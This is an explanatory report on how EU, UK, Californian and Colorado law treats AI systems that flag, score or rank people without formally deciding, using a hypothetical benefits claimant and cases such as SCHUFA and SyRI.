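# Harm from AI systems that flag, score or rank people but make no formal decision

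## How a system can harm people without deciding anything

Governments, banks and hospitals use AI systems to sort people as well as to make decisions about them. A benefits agency's model flags claims that look like fraud, a bank's model scores payments, and a hospital's model ranks patients by expected need. Staff then make any decision that follows. Many laws and policies on AI impose duties only where a system makes a decision about a person, or influences one strongly enough. These decision-focused rules often don't cover systems that sort people, even though a flag can stop a payment, freeze an account or delay treatment weeks before anyone makes a decision.

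A hypothetical case shows how a system can harm someone without deciding anything. Ruth works part-time in a bakery and gets £640 a month from a state agency towards her rent. On 3 March she reports a new address. That night the agency's fraud model compares her updated record with past fraud cases and gives her claim 81 points out of 100. The agency has set its software to flag every claim above 75 and send it to a verification team. The team has standing instructions to stop payment while a case is open, so Ruth does not receive the £640 due on 10 March. On 19 March an officer reaches her file and writes to ask for her tenancy agreement, three months of bank statements and a letter from her employer. Ruth posts them on 27 March. On 14 April, after a second payment has also failed to arrive, the officer approves the claim in full and releases the arrears.

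The only decision in Ruth's file is in her favour, so the agency will not count her among its refusals. She also cannot appeal the pause, because the agency treats it as an administrative step. But the pause left her without money for the rent for five weeks. She borrowed from her sister, paid her landlord a late fee and lost a morning's wages collecting the employer's letter. The agency's back payment covers none of this.

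The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a real parallel that involved no AI. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, suspended Child Benefit for thousands of families whose travel records suggested they had left the country, and asked for proof of residence afterwards. According to the report, over 8,000 of the claimants who lost their payments without warning were eligible all along.

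### The terms

An *output* is whatever a system produces about a person or case. The first output about Ruth was a *score*, a number that estimates a risk or a need. Many scores only put cases in order, so her 81 did not mean an 81% chance of fraud. The next output was a *flag*, a mark that singles out a case for further checks, which the system added automatically because 81 is above the threshold of 75. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, describes the same sequence of score, threshold and staff review in the model that screens requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age.

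*Triage* means sorting cases by urgency or risk, so that staff handle some sooner or more closely than others. *Routing* means sending a case to a particular queue, office or procedure, in Ruth's case the verification team. The pause in her payments was an *interim measure*, a step taken before any final decision. People at the agency, not the model, chose that measure when they set the threshold and wrote the instruction to stop payment. Under a different instruction, the same flag would have led only to an exchange of letters with her.

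Ruth is also a *false positive*, a person whom the system flagged although nothing was wrong. The number of others in her position depends on two further quantities. Suppose the agency pays 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, and the model flags 5,000 claims, of which 1,500 are fraudulent. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that have the feature being looked for, is 2%. The model's *precision*, the share of flagged cases that have that feature, is 30%. By most standards this is a good model, because it finds three quarters of the fraud and a flagged claim is fifteen times as likely to be fraudulent as one drawn at random. But the other 3,500 flagged claims belong to honest people, who go through what Ruth went through.

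The invented figures are fairly close to real ones. HMRC estimated fraud and error in Child Benefit at 2.0% of spending, which is only a rough guide to the share of cases. The National Audit Office found that HMRC had confirmed ineligibility in 38% of the matches it had investigated in the 2025 rollout.

### Why lawmakers attach duties to decisions

The case for decision-focused rules is stronger than Ruth's story suggests. A legal duty needs a trigger that a company, a regulator and a court can all recognise. A decision has a date, an author and a person it applies to. The author can give reasons, and a tribunal can examine them and substitute a different decision. A score may change every time a record changes, and it is unclear what a tribunal should do with an appeal against a score that nobody has yet acted on. Duties at the point of decision also cover earlier mistakes, because an official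 who must justify a refusal has to defend the score behind it.

Most software is harmless. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 409 entries in the Canadian government's first public register of its AI systems. About 86% of the systems serve the government's own staff, and many of them search, summarise or translate documents. Only 21.4% use personal information, although another 24.4% of the entries do not specify their data. If every output triggered legal duties, officials would have to write impact assessments for transcription tools and would have less time for systems more likely to cause harm. The European Commission reasons similarly in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which interpret the EU's AI Act. The Act reserves demanding duties for "high-risk" systems, and the Commission argues that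 its short list of high-risk uses keeps those duties proportionate and spares most systems a needless burden.

Flags can also spare people trouble. An agency that pays out money has to check claims somehow, and the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used to require every new Universal Credit claimant to attend an appointment before it paid an advance. In the department's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the model that *Counsel* describes, officials argue that targeted checks are easier on legitimate claimants as a whole. They report that the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as random selection, and that a flagged request which staff then approve arrives a median of one day later than it otherwise would. But the median doesn't show how long the longest waits are, and Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud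 algorithm?* puts the model's direct savings at under £5 million over three years. Still, a day's wait for some people may well be better than an appointment for everyone, and a law that made flags harder to use could bring the appointments back.

Some practitioners give moral reasons for letting software flag people but not decide their cases. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on a model for allocating humanitarian aid, sets the rule that software may build a queue for human review but may never reject anyone by itself. *AllotNet* argues that technology can change the work quickly where a mistake means a wasted trip, but should change it slowly where a mistake means someone loses their aid.

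Another argument is that the problem is welfare administration and has little to do with AI. Zajko (2023), in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance*, traces suspicion of claimants back long before machine learning and thinks that critics often blame the technology for older problems. If it is unfair to stop Ruth's rent money on a suspicion, it is just as unfair when the suspicion comes from a neighbour's phone call, so benefits law seems the right place to forbid it. HMRC's suspensions fit this view well, since a law on AI might not have applied to them.

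These arguments have force, but the main legal test built on them assumes that a system does harm by changing the result of a decision. The test is whether an output materially influences the outcome of a decision, even if a person makes it. Legislators in the EU and Colorado have both adopted versions of this test. The European Commission explains the EU's exemption for some systems on the high-risk list by saying that such a system typically does not materially influence the outcome and "therefore does not lead to a significant risk of harm". Ruth's claim shows that this conclusion does not follow. The officer reached the same result the agency would have reached without any model, so the flag did not influence the outcome, but she still went five weeks without money.

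### Three routes to low-risk treatment

A system like the one that flagged Ruth can escape close scrutiny because the law excludes it, its provider assesses it as exempt, or the organisation using it says it only supports decisions.

The simplest way for a system to escape regulation is for the law to exclude it. The EU's list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, so the high-risk duties do not apply to a use missing from it, whatever harm it does. The European Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses an AI system to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering. The firm acts on its own behalf and not for the police, so its system is not high-risk under the heading of law enforcement. The entry on public benefits covers only public authorities and those acting for them, and *AllotNet* points out that it may therefore exclude a non-governmental organisation using a tool on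 its own caseload. Other software may fall outside the Act altogether, because the Act applies only to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. The European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system meets that definition, and plain data matching like HMRC's might not.

Self-assessment, by contrast, applies to systems that are on the list. The provider, meaning the organisation that builds or sells the system, may judge it exempt if it meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a preparatory task. Once the provider has documented its reasoning and registered the system in an EU database, the high-risk duties bind neither the provider nor the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The European Commission reads the exemption narrowly. It is not available to any system that performs profiling, the automated use of personal data to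 evaluate or predict something about a person, and a system does not qualify just because the provider requires a human in the process. Authorities can overrule a provider and can fine one that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. But no outside body has to check the assessment first, and the Commission accepts that some risks may remain in an exempt system. The Commission's draft guidelines are not binding, and the high-risk duties will not apply until 2 December 2027.

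A deployer's description of its system may have no legal force, but it shapes how officials, journalists and claimants see the system. In its public record of the Universal Credit advances model, the Department for Work and Pensions states that there is "no automated decision making" and that claimants can appeal payment decisions in the usual way, "with no distinct process for the model". The record supports this with a serious safeguard, which is that staff who review a request do not see its risk rating or learn that the model referred it. This protects the decision from the model's influence but does nothing about the wait while a request is reviewed, and claimants have no separate way to challenge the referral.

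The wording of official descriptions matters here. In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023 and what proportion officials had upheld. In the UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that the department does not use such models to "refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no referral figures. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) described a trial in which a model picks claims for review and staff make all the decisions. Both accounts can be true, since a review is not a fraud investigation and a referral through a member of staff is not direct, but a claimant who has to produce bank statements may not notice the difference. Das and colleagues found similar wording across the Canadian register, which presents AI as "reliable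 tooling" and seldom as something a person might contest.

The evidence needed to judge a system depends on which route it took. The text of the law is enough to check an exclusion, and a provider that exempted itself should have a written assessment. "Mere support" is a claim about daily practice, so testing it requires records of how long flagged cases wait, what happens to payments in the meantime, and how often staff disagree with the flag.

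### Four kinds of harm

The most visible harm comes from *interim measures*, such as pausing Ruth's rent money or freezing a bank account. The organisation can reverse the measure and pay what it owes, but the person has to manage without the money until then, and even a short wait is harder for someone without savings.

*Intrusive investigation* can harm people even if their payments continue. They must hand over private papers, account for their movements and prove that they did nothing wrong, sometimes by a short deadline. According to the National Audit Office, some families in the Child Benefit exercise received a 14-page letter with over 70 standard questions. HMRC had expected eligible claimants to face only a small administrative burden.

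*Delay or omission* mostly affects people the system did not pick out. If a model ranks patients by need and places a very sick patient low, that patient gets no call and no letter to show that anything happened. Das and colleagues write that flagging systems do not decide outcomes but "decide what deserves attention", and attention given to one case is unavailable for another. A system that only helps people can also cause this harm. According to *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), the official assessment of Canada's visa triage system states that the system automates only positive findings of eligibility and refuses no one. Applicants without such a finding may still wait longer than those with one. Precision and false positives do not help measure this harm because both describe only the cases a system flagged.

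The last kind is a *suspicion that stays on record* after the check is over. A Dutch court considered this in a case about SyRI, a government system that linked personal data to detect welfare fraud and produced risk reports on individuals. As *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) recounts, the court held that submitting a risk report had no legal effect on the person but did affect them significantly. The court took into account both that effect and the entry of the report in a register when it assessed whether the legislation violated the right to private life. Such records can also feed into later checks, a loop Zajko describes in welfare surveillance generally. Ruth's file now contains a closed fraud review. If past reviews raise the risk score in the agency's model, her score will start higher the next time she moves house.

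## Rules that ask whether a human made the decision

Some decision-focused rules apply only if no human made the decision. The EU's 1995 data protection directive gave people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. People made little use of the right, which *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes as a "dead letter". The EU still carried it over, with few changes, into Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) traces the rule to a fear that full automation would harm human dignity and let officials give up responsibility for their decisions.

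### Article 22, element by element

Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met. There must be a decision about a person. The decision must be based "solely" on automated processing, which includes profiling. It must also either have legal effects for the person, such as refusal of entry to a country, or affect them "similarly significantly". An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, have a human intervene and contest the result.

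Suppose Ruth, who went five weeks without her rent money, lived in an EU country. Four events in her file might count as the decision: the score of 81, the flag, the pause in her payments and the officer's approval in April.

On any reading, the approval does not rest solely on automated processing, because Ruth's officer read her documents and cleared her despite the flag. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, summarised by Palmiotto, require human involvement to be meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to influence the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The involvement of an employee who signs whatever the system produces is not meaningful. FPF (2022), a survey of European cases by the Future of Privacy Forum, likewise treats some decisions as solely automated even though a human took part.

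No human took part in producing the score or the flag, but neither has any effect until somebody acts on it. If the agency had ignored Ruth's score of 81, she would never have known about it. A score or flag therefore tends to fail the condition of legal or significant effects, unless the law counts what people later do with it as its effect. An agency can also deny that a flag is a decision. Between 2015 and 2020 the UK Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and gave those rated riskier more scrutiny. When two campaign groups challenged it, the Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court heard the case.

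Ruth's best argument is that the pause was itself a decision covered by Article 22. The GDPR's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", and a stopped payment is a measure in the ordinary sense of the word. No officer had opened her file when the payment stopped, and an employee who carries out a standing instruction without looking at the case has no meaningful involvement in the decision. The effect was surely significant, since the guidelines count effects on a person's circumstances, and Ruth could not pay her landlord. The agency would answer that the pause was one step in a procedure that ended with a human decision. If a court agreed, Article 22 would protect Ruth only against the April decision, which she has no reason to challenge.

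Even if Ruth won this argument, the pause might still be lawful. The preamble lists fraud and tax-evasion monitoring among the purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions. If such a law existed, the pause would not be banned, but Ruth would have the right to have a human review it, to give her side and to challenge it. For someone waiting for rent money, a quick human review may be more useful than a ban.

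Most systems that assist officials fall outside the prohibition. *The European Union general data protection regulation* observes that much automated decision-making supplements human judgment and so appears to escape it. The rest of the GDPR still applies to those systems, so an organisation needs a legal basis for using personal data, must be open about the use and must keep the data accurate. Ruth could use these general rights to demand a copy of her data and have a wrong address corrected, but not to insist that a human look at the pause.

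### When software chooses who reaches a human

Ruth's case depends on which step in a chain a court treats as the decision. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) examined this problem in "multi-stage profiling", where automated and manual steps follow one another. They used simplified versions of real systems to identify five complications for Article 22.

An employer might receive 1,000 applications and use software to rank them and pass the top 50 to a recruiter. The recruiter reads all 50 carefully and hires one person. The employer can truthfully say that a human decided whom to hire, but nobody read the other 950 applications. Binns and Veale describe this as an early automated stage that rules out later outcomes despite human input. They also warn that human input can be adequate for a process as a whole while software alone handles some of the people in it. Anyone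 judging such a system should therefore check what a human did for each group the software creates, because an average across all applicants would hide the lack of review for the 950.

It is also unclear at which step the employer rejected those 950 people. It could have been the ranking, the choice of 50 as the cut-off or the final hire. Article 22 does not settle this, and the answer affects who owes the applicants an explanation.

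The condition of significant effects raises a different difficulty, which is whether possible effects count or only actual ones. The model at Ruth's agency scores 100,000 claims and flags 5,000. If possible effects count, the agency owes safeguards to all 100,000 claimants, since any of them might lose a payment. If only actual effects count, it owes safeguards to the 5,000. But the GDPR requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions when they collect the data, and at that point the agency doesn't know whom the model will flag.

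Focusing on the last step also draws attention away from the earlier ones. Hildebrandt, reviewing the article for the online law journal Jotwell, explains that earlier automated steps shape the choices left to the person who decides. For example, a recruiter who sees only the top 50 names can choose well among them without knowing that a better candidate was ranked 51st.

Fraud and security checks often reverse the recruitment pattern, so that the software lets most people through and sends the rest to a human. The rules of ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who do not need a visa, provide for automatic authorisation if a search of databases and risk indicators finds nothing, and for a manual decision by national officials if it finds a match. Norway's immigration directorate has a similar arrangement for some residence and citizenship applications. Palmiotto concludes,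 following Binns and Veale, that Article 22 covers favourable decisions as well as adverse ones, because the GDPR, unlike the EU's parallel law for the police, is not limited to "adverse" effects. On this reading, Article 22 oddly protects a traveller whom the system clears at once, but not one whom it flags and who has to wait for a human decision.

Discrimination law may help some of the people who wait. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) analyse a design in which a lender's model withholds its prediction when it is too uncertain, and a loan officer decides unaided. They argue that models are often less certain about groups with little history in the data, so applicants from those groups would face slower and less consistent handling more often. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, that difference in process could count as a disadvantage even if the loan officer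 approves the loan. An applicant would have to show that the burden falls unequally on a protected group, and the lender could still defend the design as a proportionate way to reduce errors. The argument does not help people who are wrongly flagged by a system whose errors fall equally across groups.

Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could interpret Article 22 clearly, fairly and consistently for many realistic processes. Two judgments, one shortly before their paper and one two years after it, give some idea of how courts have dealt with this difficulty.

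### SyRI: a significant effect without a ruling on Article 22

The Dutch SyRI system flagged people in several stages, most of them secret. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, a foundation called the Information Bureau combined files from several public bodies, replaced names with codes and compared the records with a risk model. It then restored the identities in the suspicious cases and sent them to the ministry for further examination. Anyone still under suspicion after that became the subject of a risk report. The government did not publish the risk model, the algorithm or the ministry's method.

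Civil society organisations argued in court that submitting a risk report was a prohibited automated decision. Staff removed false positives beforehand, but the organisations said this was not meaningful human intervention. The state denied that there was an automated decision and added that, if there was one, it met the exceptions.

The Hague District Court (2020) agreed that a report had a significant effect, though not a legal one, since SyRI was not meant to change anyone's legal position. A report could stay in a register for two years, and the participating bodies could use it for up to 20 months. Police and prosecutors could learn of it on request. The court gave little weight to the state's assurances that a report might lead to nothing and could never be the sole basis for a sanction. This helps anyone in Ruth's position because the court treated a suspicion on file as an effect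 in itself.

The court then declined to say whether a risk report met the GDPR's definition of an automated decision. It was reviewing the legislation under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Both sides accepted that linking the data interfered with private life, so the court did not need to find that any decision had been made. It accepted that welfare fraud was serious enough to justify action, but held that the legislation lacked sufficient safeguards and was therefore unlawful. The court had noted that the risk model was secret and that nobody had a duty to tell people about the reports on them.

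Human rights law can thus cover a flag that Article 22 might not, but this route is slow and uncertain. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* stresses that the ruling is tied to the circumstances of the case and has limited bearing on automated fraud detection in general. The Convention also binds states, so a customer whose bank freezes an account can't rely on it against the bank in the same way.

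### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023. A bank had refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score, 85.96%, and outlined its method. It refused to say which factors it used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy, and said that it only supplied information to its partners, who made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and the court that heard her appeal asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

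In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), generally known as SCHUFA, the CJEU held that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability about someone. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. The court relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the applicant's score was insufficient. It concluded that the score affected OQ at least significantly, because it played a "determining role" in the refusal of her loan.

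The court also worried that people could lose protection when one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. If SCHUFA's score were only a preparatory act, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind it to OQ, because the duty to explain applies to the automated decision. The bank might have to explain it but could not, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

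The SCHUFA judgment was an advance for people whom software scores. Before it, a company that sold scores could argue, as SCHUFA did, that its customers made the decisions. Now the company may have to comply with Article 22 itself. The judgment does not ban credit scores, and the CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

It remains unclear how heavily a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. The phrase "almost all cases" describes the evidence rather than setting a threshold, and the court gave no percentage. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, doubt that evidence. In their experience as lawyers, contracts with credit agencies typically require lenders not to decide on the score alone, and they think a score that is one factor among several stays outside Article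 22. However, a contract is weak evidence of what lenders do, and the court looked at results. Palmiotto considers SCHUFA a clear-cut case on its facts and expects the idea of a determining role to be harder to apply where officials have more discretion.

Whether a score counts as a decision may also depend on who buys it. In Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), Genicot notes that the same number could be a decision when one bank applies it as a cut-off but not when another weighs it with other evidence. The credit agency has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know which bank will buy the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, and points to a US law that gives consumers access to their scores and the main factors behind them, whatever the later use. Genicot's approach would be easier to apply, but it would also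 cover scores that nobody acts on.

The test has a further weakness when applied to fraud flags. The model at Ruth's agency has a precision of 30%, so if officers investigate properly, a flag leads to refusal in 30% of cases, far less often than in SCHUFA. If a court looks only at the final outcome, a less accurate fraud model is less likely to fall under Article 22, because officers clear more of the people it flags. Yet each of those people has been investigated for nothing. If the court looks instead at the pause, the flag plays a determining role in whether a claimant gets paid that month, because every flagged claim is paused.

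The agency could also try to distinguish SCHUFA because that case involved three parties. The CJEU was concerned about a gap that arose when the scorer and the decision-maker were different companies, whereas Ruth's agency does both jobs and can explain its own model. Boardman and Lölfing suggest that courts may have room to treat cases without that gap differently. The better answer in Ruth's case is that the gap was only one of the court's arguments. The court first interpreted "decision" in a way that did not depend on the number of companies involved.

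### Later cases and the proposed amendment

The CJEU ruled on credit scoring again in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that a person in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A bare formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The ruling strengthens Article 22 for the people it covers, since SCHUFA's broad description of its method would probably no longer be enough, but it does not widen the category of decisions that count as automated.

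The EU's AI Act has its own human oversight duties. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues, based on the SCHUFA judgment, that a company can meet those duties and still make an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The oversight duties concern how providers and deployers set up a system, whereas Article 22 depends on how the organisation reaches each decision in practice.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The current text starts from a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, whereas the new text would list the circumstances in which organisations may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would give up a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft of the member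 states' first compromise text had dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing Article 22 remains law until those negotiations end. The Commission's proposal would matter a good deal to people whom software refuses outright, but less to people whom it flags for human review, because the text still covers only "solely" automated decisions.

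### The British and Californian versions

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, confirms in *Does article 22 apply to our use of profiling tools?* that all the Act's data protection provisions are now in force. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can also specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

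Much of this puts the older European guidelines into statute. The larger change is that British organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

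When a system only flags people, the result of the British test depends on which step counts as the decision. The Department for Work and Pensions hides the risk rating from staff who review requests for Universal Credit advances. This is good evidence of meaningful human involvement in the payment decision, but not in the referral. A claimant would have to show that the referral, or the delay it causes, is itself a significant decision. That would be difficult if the delay were the median of one day, and easier if it were as long as Ruth's.

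California's rules define human involvement more precisely. The California Privacy Protection Agency completed them in September 2025, and as adopted they give businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply with the provisions on automated decisions. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets all three requirements, the business must notify people beforehand, explain the technology's use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

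These criteria are easier to check than the word "meaningful", because an auditor can find out whether staff were trained, opened the file and could overrule the system. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, but the agency removed that wording before it adopted the rules. The rules therefore do not cover a score that a trained employee properly considers, however much it shapes the result. They also define a significant decision as one that provides or denies something, such as a loan, a home, a job or health care, and a delay is not obviously a denial. Ruth could not use the rules even if her pause qualified, because they bind businesses and not public agencies.

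## Rules that ask how much the output influences the decision

California's privacy agency dropped wording that would have covered software that helps a person decide. The EU's AI Act and a new law in Colorado do cover such software if its output has enough influence on the decision, so they can apply even when a trained official reads every file. But both laws exclude some uses of AI regardless of their influence, and many of these are fraud checks like the one that stopped Ruth's rent money.

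### How the AI Act classifies a system

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Most systems that sort people become high-risk because their use appears in Annex III, a list that covers eight areas from biometrics to the courts. Point 5 of the list deals with essential services and has four entries:

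- (a) systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them
- (b) systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or set a credit score, except those for detecting financial fraud
- (c) systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance
- (d) systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for emergency services or triage emergency patients

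Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission says in its draft guidelines that human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the list, because a person at the end of the process does not change what the system is for. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, human involvement can take a decision outside the rule.

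The Commission published the guidelines for consultation in May 2026 and had apparently not adopted a final version by early December. The examples in the guidelines may therefore change, and only the CJEU can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

### The exemption for systems with little influence

Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a provider can exempt a listed system if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects departures from past patterns of decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The European Commission gives examples of each.

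Narrow procedural tasks include turning scanned pages into text and spotting duplicates. In a visa office, a system that files papers under headings such as "travel itinerary" could be exempt, but one that ranks the papers or marks some as less useful could not. A writing tool that tidies an official's finished report could count as improving human work, provided its changes don't affect anyone's rights or position. A system that looks for inconsistencies in past benefit decisions could also be exempt, as long as it proposes no outcome in a live case and a person properly reviews what it finds. Preparatory work includes indexing files or pointing an official to the relevant law, but not recommending a result or evaluating the particular case.

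In the draft, a chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age can be exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk. A tool that summarises medical reports for a decision on health benefits can also be exempt, because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This reasoning holds only if case handlers do review it. If an official reads only the summary, the applicant can lose the benefit because the software left out a symptom. Anyone checking such an exemption should ask which documents staff open, since the provider's assessment is about intended use and may not reflect daily practice.

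None of the four grounds applies to a system that profiles people, such as the model that scored Ruth. If her agency were in the EU, the supplier could not exempt the model even by proving that officers always ignored the score. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, and a customs model that rates a shipment's risk from its contents and route does not profile people because it evaluates goods.

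The influence test therefore matters less for scores about people than for systems that examine documents. Suppose Ruth's agency used a model that only looked for signs of forgery in tenancy agreements. The supplier could argue that the model evaluates the document, not Ruth, but it would still need one of the four grounds, and a finding that a document looks forged is hard to present as a mere procedural step. A system that spots incomplete forms and starts their return to the applicant has a better chance, because the Commission gives it as an example of a narrow procedural task. Such a system can still delay a claimant's money if it returns a complete form by mistake.

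The provider's written assessment must describe the system's purpose, explain why the use is on the list, identify the ground for exemption and say why the system does not profile people. An outsider can check the last point most easily, because a provider whose system gives each person a risk level will struggle to explain why that isn't profiling.

### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (the Digital Omnibus on AI) amended the Act in July 2026. It is separate from the proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. Providers must still document and register an exemption, but they now file less information in the EU database. The preamble justifies the change as a way to cut costs but also calls registration crucial for public accountability. National authorities can ask for the full assessment. Claimants and journalists have only the database entry, which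 may be enough to show that a provider exempted its system but not whether it was right to do so.

The regulation also postponed the start of the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027. One reason was a lack of technical standards that providers could follow to show compliance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

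Systems already in use have more time to comply. The European Commission explains that the Act covers older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A benefits agency that already runs a fraud model could therefore keep flagging people for more than three years without meeting the high-risk requirements.

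### Why a benefits fraud flag is high-risk

One example in the draft guidelines is close to Ruth's case. An AI system checks applications for public benefits for irregularities or signs of fraud and flags some for investigation. A human case handler then assesses whether the claim is fraudulent. The European Commission classifies this system as high-risk because the flag determines whether an application faces "further scrutiny, delay, suspension or potential refusal". It adds that flags affect whether people keep their benefits as well as whether they are awarded them, so the reasoning should also apply to someone like Ruth, who was already receiving payments.

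This idea of influence is broader than the one in the Act's preamble. Under the preamble, a system lacks material influence if it does not affect the substance of a decision and thereby its outcome, which is true of Ruth's flag. In the benefits example, however, the Commission counts influence on *access* to the benefit, and a person whose payment stops for five weeks has lost access to it. The draft likewise treats a system that evaluates benefit applications and ranks them for processing as high-risk, partly because it affects when people get their money.

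A supplier could dispute this reading, but the Commission has the better argument. Point 5(a) is about evaluating eligibility, and the supplier might say that its model predicts fraud while the case handler decides eligibility. It could also point to the same draft's passage on insurance, where the Commission cites the Act's preamble and says that fraud detection systems should not be high-risk "in general". That part of the preamble, however, concerns fraud in financial services, and the legislators wrote a fraud exception into the entry on credit but not into the entry on benefits. Checking a benefit claim for fraud is also usually a way of finding out whether the person is entitled to the money.

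A high-risk label would require the supplier to test the model's accuracy and the agency to take human oversight seriously, which might reduce the number of people in Ruth's position. It would not have paid her rent, because it does not prohibit the system or stop the agency from pausing payments while a case is open.

### What the EU list leaves out

The entry on credit has an express exception for detecting financial fraud. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that finds forged identity papers or altered bank statements in loan applications. The exception applies only if fraud detection is the system's main intended use, but it then applies even when the output later feeds into the credit assessment. This is hard to reconcile with another passage of the draft, which says that a system's main purpose is irrelevant if one of its purposes is credit scoring. A supplier whose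 model predicts both deception and failure to repay may therefore not qualify for the exception.

Systems for detecting money laundering do not fall under the fraud exception, because the Commission regards money laundering as a separate matter under other EU legislation. The entry still does not cover them, because they do not normally assess whether someone can repay a loan. It does cover them if a bank links them to its credit scoring and intends them to serve both purposes.

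In insurance, the list covers decisions about whether to offer a life or health policy and at what price, but it does not cover car or home insurance, or the handling of claims. The Commission accepts that a system for managing health insurance claims may affect a customer's enjoyment of the policy, but still places it outside the entry. An insurer could therefore use a model to hold back payment for an operation without taking on the duties that apply to high-risk systems. Yet a public authority's AI system is high-risk if it decides which applications for health care need an in-depth outside examination, even if a case handler decides whether to forward each one.

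The list also leaves out systems that only indicate which office or official should handle a benefit application. The Commission reasons that they do not evaluate anyone's eligibility. Ruth's agency could not rely on this, because its software sent her to the verification team based on a fraud score. An agency also cannot avoid the rules by buying the scoring and the routing as separate products. The draft treats linked components as one system if together they materially influence an individual decision, and it applies the same principle to AI agents. But a system that allocates claims by postcode could send one claimant to an office with a two-day queue and another to one with a six-week queue. The second claimant would wait as long as if a model had ranked her last, and the system would still be outside the list.

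### Colorado's test of material influence

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will apply to decisions from 1 January 2027. It replaces the state's 2024 AI law, whose coverage depended on whether a system was a "substantial factor" in a decision. The 2024 law required deployers to carry out impact assessments. The new law does not, and relies mainly on notices, correction of wrong data and human review.

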